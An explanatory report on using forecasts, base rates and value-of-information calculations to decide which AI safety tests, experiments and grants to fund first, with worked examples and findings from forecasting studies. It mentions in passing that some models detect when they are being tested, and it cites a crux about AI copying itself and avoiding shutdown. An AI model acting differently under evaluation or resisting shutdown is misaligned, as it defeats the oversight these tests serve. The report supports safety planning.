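# Using forecasts and track records to prioritise AI safety work when evaluation budgets are limited

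## What is in short supply, and what could a forecast add?

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how people might prevent it. Practitioners propose research projects, run experiments, and test AI systems before and after release, but they can't examine all of this work closely. One response is to assign probabilities to how a project, experiment or test will turn out, and use these forecasts to help decide what to examine first.

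An *evaluation* is any step that takes significant money, staff time or compute (processing power, mostly on specialised chips) to find out how good or how dangerous something is. Examples include carefully reviewing a grant proposal and spending a week trying to make a chatbot help with a cyberattack. The *evaluation budget* is the amount of these resources available. A *prioritisation model* is any rule, even a three-column spreadsheet, that uses forecasts, stakes and the resources each evaluation needs to decide the order of work.

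### How small the budgets are

Britain tests advanced AI models through a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, making it a big operation for this field. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models to date. The government has since decided to disband the department. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who expected the reorganisation to take 12 months and equated that with three generations of frontier models (the most capable models of their day). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute, over an unstated number of years.

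The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal 2026, in a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts CAISI's existing base funding at $11 million and has asked for another $16 million.

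NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* also gives a rare official estimate of what evaluation money buys. CAISI would publish eight testing reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 it would publish twelve with the increase and five without it. The extra $16 million would also pay for research and for rapid testing of security threats, so dividing it by the four additional reports would overstate the price of a report. The four reports expected without the increase are very few, and the increase is not yet secured. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the bill that would fund NIST's parent department, was still a committee draft on 12 November.

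Hiring is also rather slow, even when there is money for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. NIST wants to add 34 posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists at salaries of roughly $144,000 or $169,000. Jay Obernolte, the congressman whose bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, said at the same hearing that the real need would probably be closer to $100 million. According to Transformer's commentary piece *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

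Good tests are scarce too. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, has 228 tasks in its suite, but only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. With only five such tasks, one lucky success moves a system's score on them by 20 percentage points. Writing more is slow, since a specialist needs at least two full working days just to do such a task once. Some models can also now detect when they are being tested. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice and calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects the test. Such evaluations will presumably cost more than the ones they replace.

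### Who has to choose, and between what

Scarcity forces a choice in three places.

Funding is one of the things in short supply. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for outside research on AI security and pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If every winner took the maximum, the fund would support 25 projects. Applicants may propose to protect critical systems from failure or to prevent misuse, so reviewers have to compare proposals that have almost nothing in common. Reading them properly uses up the evaluation budget before the fund pays any grants.

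Another is the choice of experiments. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues list two ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of such models: filtering the training data, which they call the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and "unlearning", which tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Testing filtering requires training a model from scratch, whereas a team can test unlearning with far less compute by applying it to an existing model and then trying to train the knowledge back in. A team with enough compute for only one serious filtering experiment must therefore choose between that and several unlearning experiments, which are perhaps more likely to fail.

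Testing is also in short supply. Suppose CAISI gets no budget increase and has four reports to publish in 2027. NIST wants it to cover cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and leading Chinese models. A tester could use one of the four reports on a minor update from a well-known American company or on an unfamiliar model from a new company, and would then still have to choose the test scenarios.

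A test run may take days and an experiment months, but it can take years to learn whether a grant was a good idea, if that ever becomes clear. People will therefore learn fastest from past choices about test runs and slowest from those about grants.

### Some vocabulary

Suppose a researcher asks the Challenge Fund for £200,000 to develop an unlearning method that removes knowledge of dangerous pathogens from an open-weight model.

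A *probability forecast* is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that states how likely the forecaster thinks a specified event is. A reviewer might say there is a 30% chance that the method will hold up against attack. For that number to mean anything, the question has to *resolve*, meaning that someone can eventually settle it as true or false. "Will the method be useful?" never resolves. A better question specifies the attackers, how much retraining they may do, the exam used to measure the model's knowledge, the score that counts as failure, and a closing date. Writing such questions is tedious and takes much of the skill in forecasting.

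A *track record* is a forecaster's past forecasts scored against what happened. Some people have long track records on elections and economic statistics but none on unlearning methods. Whether their skill carries over to unlearning methods is an empirical question.

The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Say that the fund has closed 50 earlier grants, and 10 of them produced a method that another team later used. The base rate is 20%, and a reviewer who knows nothing else about the new proposal should start near that figure. The base rate depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and reasonable people choose different ones. If only 6 of the 50 grants concerned unlearning, and 3 of those succeeded, the narrower reference class gives a base rate of 50%, but from only six cases.

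A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. At CAISI, for example, NIST proposes to judge the extra funding by the number of published reports on frontier models, presumably because nobody can count the harms that good testing averts. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, although people familiar with the centre said that testing and research continued. In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the division had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. A count of reports would now suggest that testing had collapsed, when by Transformer's account it had continued. The count could just as easily overstate testing if an office under pressure to reach eight reports published eight thin ones.

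Finally, *triage* is a quick sorting of items into those to examine now, later or not at all. It takes less time than a full evaluation and can establish less. A reviewer doing triage might spend ten minutes on the unlearning proposal, note the base rate and an obvious weakness, and put it in the "later" pile. A full evaluation might take two days, with calls to the applicant and an independent look at preliminary results. Ten minutes of triage cannot show that a proposal is good, but it can sometimes show that the two days would be better spent on a different one. People mostly want forecasts here to help them make that choice.

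### Setting priorities without scores

Most priorities in AI safety are set without scored forecasts, most visibly through expert consensus. The Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. Bengio and colleagues say it is needed because capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks.

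The result is a list of priorities. Under cyber misuse, for instance, it includes better accounts of how attackers might use AI, harder tests of offensive ability, tools that favour defenders, monitoring of groups of AI agents, stress tests of openly released models, and shared reporting of serious incidents. All six seem sensible, but a funder who can afford only two can't use the list to choose between them, because it has no ranking, costs or estimates of how likely any of the work is to succeed.

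The document still does things no table of probabilities could do. It gets competing companies and countries to agree on something, and it separates problems that need research from problems that need something else. For example, Bengio and colleagues judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and think the difficulty lies in standards and adoption. The list also responds to evidence, if loosely. The 2025 edition had three broad areas (risk assessment, development and control), and the 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient. But a list of priorities does not record how many incidents each contributor expected, so nobody can work out later whose judgement deserved more weight.

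Surveys of researchers get closer to a ranking. Respondents rate a list of research areas for importance (how much a solution would matter) and tractability (how much progress additional work would make), and the organisers sort the areas by average rating. The spread of answers also shows where respondents disagree. But a tractability rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a prediction of any particular outcome, so later events can't contradict it. Survey answers are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing how a question is framed can shift experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Language models largely drafted this review, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. Ratings on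 a five-point scale could well be just as sensitive to wording.

Funders also use their own judgement. A programme officer reads the proposal, talks to the applicant and to people who know the work, and decides. This judgement can be very good. For example, an experienced officer may notice that an applicant tends to finish things, which few questionnaires cover. The weakness is that once officers know how a grant turned out, they misremember how confident they were, recalling doubts if it failed and confidence if it succeeded.

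### What the number adds, and what it leaves out

A scored forecast is an explicit claim that can turn out to be wrong. If the officer had written down 30% before the decision, misremembering it later could not have changed the recorded estimate.

Strictly speaking, one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 30%, since things with a 30% chance happen all the time. The claim becomes testable in bulk. Take 100 separate forecasts of 30%. If the forecaster is right about the odds and the events are independent of one another, about 30 should come true, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. A result of 34 is unremarkable. A result of 60 lies more than six standard deviations away, and the forecaster has been badly underestimating something. (How to condense such a record into one score, and which score to use when only a few items can be chosen, is a subject of its own.)

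AI safety has few resolved forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, writing about forecasts of advanced AI in general, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main signs that the field's forecasting infrastructure is immature. The shortage is slightly worse now that CAISI no longer publishes its results, because outsiders can't check their forecasts of what it will find in a given model.

Even with a longer record, forecasts would not include a judgement of how much an outcome matters. Suppose a tester has time for only one of two systems. Forecasters give a 40% chance that a customer-service agent will leak users' private data under test, and a 2% chance that a science assistant will give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. Suppose also that the tests cost the same and that either would lead to a fix. The first probability is 20 times the second, so the tester should choose the science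 assistant only if its failure would be more than 20 times as bad. Most people would say it would be far more than 20 times as bad, but that judgement depends on their values, and even a perfect forecaster could not make it for them. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about decision-makers in general, who can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions because their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

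A bare probability can also be of little use in choosing what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a particular action would change that chance, and they recommend conditional forecasts instead. For the unlearning proposal, forecasters would estimate the chance of a robust method by the closing date if the fund pays, and the chance if it does not. If the estimates are 30% and 5%, the £200,000 adds 25 percentage points. If they are 30% and 28%, because two other groups are already close, it adds only 2, even though the application form would show the same 30% chance of success in both cases. A similar comparison applies to evaluations themselves, where the *value of information* is how much better the decision would be if somebody paid for the evaluation.

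## How does a forecast decide what gets examined first?

The simplest prioritisation model uses three numbers for each item: the probability that evaluating it will turn up something useful, the gain if it does, and the cost of the evaluation. Multiplying the probability by the gain and dividing by the cost gives the expected gain per unit of budget. Evaluators then work down the list from the highest figure until the budget runs out.

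Suppose a tester has ten working weeks and four candidate tests. The figures below are illustrative, and the gains are in arbitrary units.

| Test | Chance of finding a serious, fixable flaw | Gain if found | Expected gain | Weeks | Expected gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science assistant: help with pathogens | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Customer-service agent: leaks of private data | 40% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
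| Coding agent: help with cyberattacks | 15% | 60 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Minor update to a known chatbot | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The tester examines the science assistant first, although it is the least likely to have a serious flaw, and then the customer-service agent. Together they take eight weeks. The coding agent needs five, so the tester skips it and spends one of the two remaining weeks on the chatbot update. The total expected gain is 25, and no other combination that fits into ten weeks has a higher total. The coding agent has more than twice the expected gain of the customer-service agent but ranks below it because its expected gain per week is slightly lower.

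The same arithmetic works for grants and experiments, provided that the probability used is how much the money raises the chance of success. For the unlearning project, which other groups are close to matching, that is 2% rather than 30%. Starting probabilities often come from base rates, which are hard to find for new kinds of AI system. Gains are even harder to estimate because they depend on value judgements, but writing them down at least lets colleagues challenge them. In this example, the science assistant stays in first place only if its gain is above 600.

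### When the ranking fails

Half-finished evaluations usually provide much less than half the information of complete ones, so most are worth running only in full. With an eleventh week, a tester following the rule would still choose the science assistant, the customer-service agent and the chatbot update, for an expected gain of 25 with two weeks left over. Testing only the science assistant and the coding agent would use all eleven weeks and raise the expected gain to 29.

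A tester can quickly estimate the most that following the ranking could lose by supposing that a fraction of the highest-ranked test that doesn't fit could be run. After the science assistant and the customer-service agent, three weeks remain, which is three-fifths of what the coding agent needs, so this would add 5.4 to the 24 already on the list. No real selection can beat the resulting total of 29.4, so a selection that totals 25 is at most 4.4 below the best possible. The possible loss is small when every item is small compared with the budget. When a few large items take up most of the budget, as with training runs, comparing whole combinations is better. A computer can do this quickly, since 20 items have only about a million combinations.

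When projects overlap, funding a second one can add less than its own chance of success. Suppose a funder needs one robust unlearning method and has two proposals, each with a 30% chance of producing one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so the second grant adds 21 percentage points rather than 30. If both proposals rest on the same untested idea and will succeed or fail together, the second grant adds nothing. A funder can account for overlap by recalculating, after each choice, how much each remaining project would add to those already chosen.

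Recalculating doesn't help much with items that depend on each other. One test might show whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, and another whether the model contains dangerous knowledge. Neither result alone is enough to tell whether the public is at risk. Each test could score poorly on its own even though the pair deserves a place near the top, so they should be listed as a single item.

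### What a test is worth

So far, the gain has been a number somebody entered in a column. A test result makes a system safer only if somebody does something different because of it, so the gain depends on the decision that follows.

Take a developer who must decide whether to deploy a system. Deploying a safe system gains 5, deploying a dangerous one loses 100, and holding back gains 0. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Without a test, the expected value of deploying is

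5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p.

Deploying is worth 5 − 105p, which is positive when p is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. A sensible developer deploys below that break-even probability and holds back above it, so the decision is worth 5 − 105p or 0, whichever is larger.

Now add a perfect test. The developer deploys if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise holds back. The decision is now worth 5(1 − p). The value of information is the improvement:

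value of the test = 5(1 − p) − max(0, 5 − 105p).

Below the break-even point, the test's value simplifies to 100p, because the developer would have deployed without the test and the test prevents the loss. Above it, the value is 5(1 − p), because the test lets the developer release a safe system it would otherwise have held back.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected value without the test | Expected value with the test | Value of the test |
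|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold back | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 1% | Deploy | 3.95 | 4.95 | 1.0 |

A test is worth most when the forecast probability of danger is near 4.8%, the point at which the developer's decision to release the system or hold it back would flip. A system with a 50% chance of being dangerous is ten times as likely to be dangerous as one with a 5% chance, but testing it is worth only about half as much because the developer already has good reason to hold it back. If all three tests take the same time, the 5% system goes first. If its test takes five weeks and the other two take one week each, its value is 0.95 per week and it goes last.

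The test in this example is never worth more than 5, however large the possible loss, because the developer can always avoid the loss by not deploying. A larger loss does lower the break-even probability. If deploying a dangerous system lost 10,000 rather than 100, the break-even probability would be 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. A perfect test would then be worth almost the full 5 even for a system with only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

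All of this assumes that the developer would choose sensibly without the test, which an outside tester can't always count on. If the developer will release the system unless a test proves it dangerous, the test is worth 100p at every level of risk. That is 50 for the 50% system, 5 for the 5% system and 1 for the 1% system, so the riskiest system comes first. If the developer would release the system even if the test proved it dangerous, the test is worth nothing to this decision. An outside tester therefore needs to forecast the developer's behaviour as well as the system's.

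### When the test can be wrong

Suppose that the test flags 80% of dangerous systems and also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A developer who deploys only the systems that pass can expect

0.9 × 5(1 − p) − 0.2 × 100p.

At a 5% probability of danger this comes to 3.275, against 0 without the test, so the imperfect test is worth about 3.3, compared with 4.75 for the perfect one. At 1% it is worth only 0.3. At 50% the formula gives −7.75, and the test is worth nothing because the developer would do better to hold the system back whatever the result. Even after passing, a system that started at 50% has an 18% chance of being dangerous, nearly four times the break-even probability.

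This test is useful only if the starting probability that a system is dangerous lies between about 0.6% and 18%. Below that range, the developer should deploy even after a flag, because nearly all flags would be false alarms. For the system with a 50% starting probability, the test would have to catch more than 95.5% of dangerous systems before a pass could justify deployment. A tester may therefore have to improve a test before it is worth running on the riskiest system.

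A test is less valuable when models can detect that they are being tested. If it catches only 50% of dangerous systems and its false-alarm rate stays the same, its value at a 5% forecast probability of danger drops from 3.3 to about 1.8, and at 1% it is almost zero. Repeating an unreliable test can help if the errors are independent, though how to divide a fixed number of runs is a separate problem.

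Health economists use the same kind of calculation. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes software for it that accompanies a textbook on health economic evaluation. In *voi*, Jackson, Heath and colleagues give the standard names, which are "expected value of perfect information" for the value of a perfect test and "expected value of sample information" for that of an imperfect one. Subtracting the cost of the evaluation from the latter gives the "expected net benefit of sampling". If that is negative, the evaluation isn't worth running even if there is money for it.

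### Questions that would change beliefs

The deployment example has a single decision with known gains and losses. A lot of AI safety work isn't tied to a decision like that, and a funder may want to know which questions, once answered, would most change people's estimates of long-run danger. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, tried to find such questions between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

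A *conditional tree* is a diagram of possible events, each of which raises or lowers the probability of some final outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as the population falling below 5,000. They held interviews of about an hour with 21 experts, mostly in AI risk, and three superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments). Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

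The interviews yielded 75 questions, which was too many to examine properly. Eight superforecasters each triaged them at about a minute per question, and 13 went into a longer survey at about 20 minutes per question. In total, the triage took the group about 10 hours and the longer survey about 35. Giving all 75 questions 20 minutes each would have taken them 200 hours. After a follow-up survey, the comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

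To score a question, write U for extinction and c for a "yes" answer. The forecaster gives P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), which is the probability of extinction if the answer is yes. The probability if the answer is no then follows:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)].

McCaslin and colleagues define the value of information (VOI) as the expected change in belief:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + [1 − P(c)] × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

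KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q has moved from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The best possible question would settle whether extinction happens. Its VOI is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] ln[1 − P(U)].

Dividing VOI by H(U) gives VOI as a percentage of its maximum, which makes it fairer to compare someone who starts at 0.1% with someone who starts at 20%.

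For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, free movement, the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if this happened, and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The question's value of information (VOI) is therefore about 0.0020, or 25% of the maximum of about 0.0079, even though the event is unlikely.

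Forecasters' conditional probabilities were often inconsistent with their overall forecasts at first. If someone gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, their overall chance of extinction must be at least 2%. If they put it at 1%, at least one of the three numbers must change. The survey software checked for this and prompted people to revise, and anyone building a prioritisation model could easily add the same check.

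### How much the conditional trees study found

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence is weaker (p = .10). The top question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. The best popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to reliably do what people intend).

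The ninefold figure is less impressive than it sounds. Platform users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked the popular ones for what they reveal about extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had also helped to select them. With only eight raters, one score can change an average a lot. The question about AI shutting people out averaged 3.55%, but only about 0.5% without one rater's score of 25%. Dropping that score lowers the average for all seven interview questions resolving by 2030 from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still well above the popular questions' average of about 0.1%.

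No difference between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so a funder can't use the study to decide which of the top few to put first. The study is still some evidence that careful interviews produce better questions than selecting by popularity does.

It is also unclear whose scores a funder should use. A separate group of 11 experts rated some of the same questions. They put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, against the superforecasters' 0.25%. The question the experts rated highest was whether the world would still lack a highly capable, well-aligned AI system in 2070, which scored 14.71% of the maximum with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The starting estimates also shifted, and by early 2024 two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one of them from 1% to 4.2%.

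The quick triage had mixed results. The superforecasters' one-minute answers were fairly similar to their later ones. Because the experts had little time, five colleagues who knew their views stood in for them when choosing questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. As a check, the researchers also included two random questions from the bottom half, and one of them, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Only four experts rated it, so this could be chance. Still, testing a couple of rejected items takes little extra work and can help show whether a triage is discarding good ones.

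The full process took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews, 75 questions with precise rules for settling them, and two rounds of forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it only for especially valuable topics with large research budgets. For other topics, they suggest developing one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models or paid crowds for part of the work. Nobody knows yet how accurate the forecasts are, since most of the earliest questions don't resolve until 2030.

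### A change in belief is not the worth of a decision

FRI's value of information measures how much an answer would change someone's belief about extinction, while the value of information in the deployment example measures how much the answer would improve a decision. The two measures can rank the same tests differently.

The perfect test removes all uncertainty about whether a system is dangerous, so FRI's percentage of the maximum is 100% for the systems with danger probabilities of 50%, 5% and 1%. Without scaling by the maximum, the expected change in belief is largest for the 50% system, which has the most uncertainty to remove. For the deployment decision, however, the test is most valuable for the 5% system.

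For the system with a 50% chance of being dangerous, the imperfect test scores about 40% of the maximum, more than two and a half times the highest average that either group gave a question in the FRI study. A flag raises the probability of danger to 89%, and a pass lowers it to 18%. But the developer should hold the system back after either result, so the test does not change the decision.

Conditional forecasts also don't show what causes what. On average, the experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems shut people out of bank accounts and elections. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a warning might also push governments to act. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that the experts might not expect the warning to provoke a useful response. It added that participants in another of its projects would be *less* worried after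 a series of escalating disasters, mostly because they expected people to react. An event with a high score may therefore be a sign of danger, a cause of it, or a prompt to reduce it, and a funder would need to know which before acting on the score.

### What would move both sides

That other project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). All eight superforecasters from the conditional trees survey took part, so the two studies are far from independent.

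The median sceptic initially estimated a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The median worried participant estimated 25%. The sceptics then worked for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31, after which their median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

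Participants also looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether tests by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would show by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

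Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. This is not very surprising because, as the Forecasting Research Institute observes, the two sides would probably disagree less already if a single question could settle most of their disagreement. The groups' other top questions mostly differed. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though widely discussed, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

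The METR question has a practical advantage over many of the high-scoring ones because people can fund an investigation of it. No amount of money can get an early answer to whether AI will kill a million people by 2050, so that question can't go on a list of tests, however informative the answer would be.

Narrowing the gap may not change what anyone does, either. One of the sceptics argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. For someone with that view, an evaluation that moved the estimate from 25% to 1% would be very informative but would not change the policy.

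## Where do the starting probabilities come from, and do they hold for AI?

Every calculation so far has started from a probability that somebody supplied, such as the 40% chance that a customer-service agent leaks private data. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases, and much of the difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar.

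### Choosing a reference class

Suppose the tester has results from 60 earlier tests of AI agents from many developers, and 12 of those tests found a serious leak, a base rate of 20%. Since those tests, the developer of the new agent has released three others, and two of them leaked, a rate of 67%. Both are reasonable reference classes. The broad one has plenty of cases, but many are coding tools that never handle customer records. The developer's own three agents probably share much of their design with the new one, but a single different result would have changed their rate by 33 percentage points.

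Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who is FRI's chief scientist, illustrates the choice with the fear in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is close for car insurance, where they suggest that estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data used. The two estimates for the AI agent differ by more than a factor of three.

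It helps to write down two or three reference classes before calculating any rates, because people tend to prefer whichever class gives the answer they expected. It also helps to check whether the choice of class would change which tests are run. In the earlier example with ten working weeks, a leak probability of 20% gives the customer-service test an expected gain of 1.0 per week, tied with the chatbot update for last place, while 67% gives it 3.3, tied with the science assistant for first. The tester doesn't need to decide between these probabilities, because the same three tests would be run either way: the coding agent test doesn't fit into ten weeks alongside the science assistant test.

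### Adjusting for a few new cases

When the choice does matter, the tester can combine the two classes. The broad rate serves as a starting point, and the few closer cases move it:

estimate = (s₀ + s) / (n₀ + n).

Here n₀ is the number of cases the broad rate counts as, and s₀ is the number of leaks among them. There are n closer cases, and s of them leaked. Suppose the broad rate counts as 10 cases, 2 of them leaks. Adding 3 new cases with 2 leaks gives 4/13, or about 31%. The three new agents raise the estimate by about half, from 20%, but it remains far below the 67% leak rate among those three alone.

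The broad rate came from 60 tests but is counted as only 10, because those tests show what agents are like on average, and one developer's agents can differ from that average however many other agents people have tested. In the usual model for this calculation, which describes the spread of rates with a beta distribution, a weight of 10 amounts to assuming that developers' true leak rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 20%. The estimate would be 21% with a weight of 100, which would suit developers who were nearly all alike, and 48% with a weight of 2, which would suit developers who differed greatly. The choice matters less with more data, and 20 leaks in 30 cases would bring the estimate to 55% even with a weight of 10.

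Some forecasts have almost no past cases to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The interviewer in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* remarks that one of the seven has been solved, which isn't much to go on. One solution in about 25 years could mean a rate of 14% per problem, or of 4% a year for the whole set, which compounds to about 46% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% by 2040. Neither the 14% nor the 4% has anything to do with AI, so the experts' forecast must rest mostly on expectations about AI.

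### When dangerous systems are rare

Base rates also determine how much work a screening test creates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a quick automated screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged systems, or about 8%, are dangerous, even though the screen correctly classifies 90% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones. Safe systems outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 99 false alarms.

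If each flagged system then needs a week of expert testing, testing them all takes 108 weeks and finds one dangerous system every 12 weeks. Testing systems at random would find one every 100 weeks, so the screen is very useful. But an agency that budgeted for ten follow-ups because it expected about ten dangerous systems would, on average, find fewer than one of them.

The screen also makes each follow-up test worth more. With the gains and losses from the deployment example, a perfect test is worth 1.0 on a random system and about 4.6 on a flagged one. A developer should hold a flagged system back until the follow-up, because its 8% chance of being dangerous is above the 4.8% break-even point.

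Reducing false alarms is the best way to save follow-up work. Halving the false alarm rate would cut the follow-ups from 108 to about 59, while catching all ten dangerous systems instead of nine would raise them to 109. A second screen with the same error rates would reduce the 108 to about 18, of which 8 would be dangerous, if the two screens made independent mistakes. Their mistakes often won't be independent, because the same odd but harmless style of answer could trigger both screens.

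The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of dangerous systems. The screen would flag about 101 systems if one were dangerous, and 140 if 50 were. Testers who don't know the base rate can learn it only by following up on at least a random sample of the flagged systems, and preferably a few that passed.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

All of these methods assume that the future will resemble the past, which is a risky assumption about AI. One of the larger tests is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of them concerned AI results that participants had thought unlikely. Superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% to the outcome on MATH (competition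 mathematics), 7.2% to that on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 20.1% to that on QuALITY (long reading passages), and 2.3% to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten assuming no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

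FRI's newer panel had similar trouble forecasting progress in coding. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the median expert expected about two. The previous top four models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The improvement is real, but three more problems solved than expected is weak evidence that experts' forecasts are five years behind.

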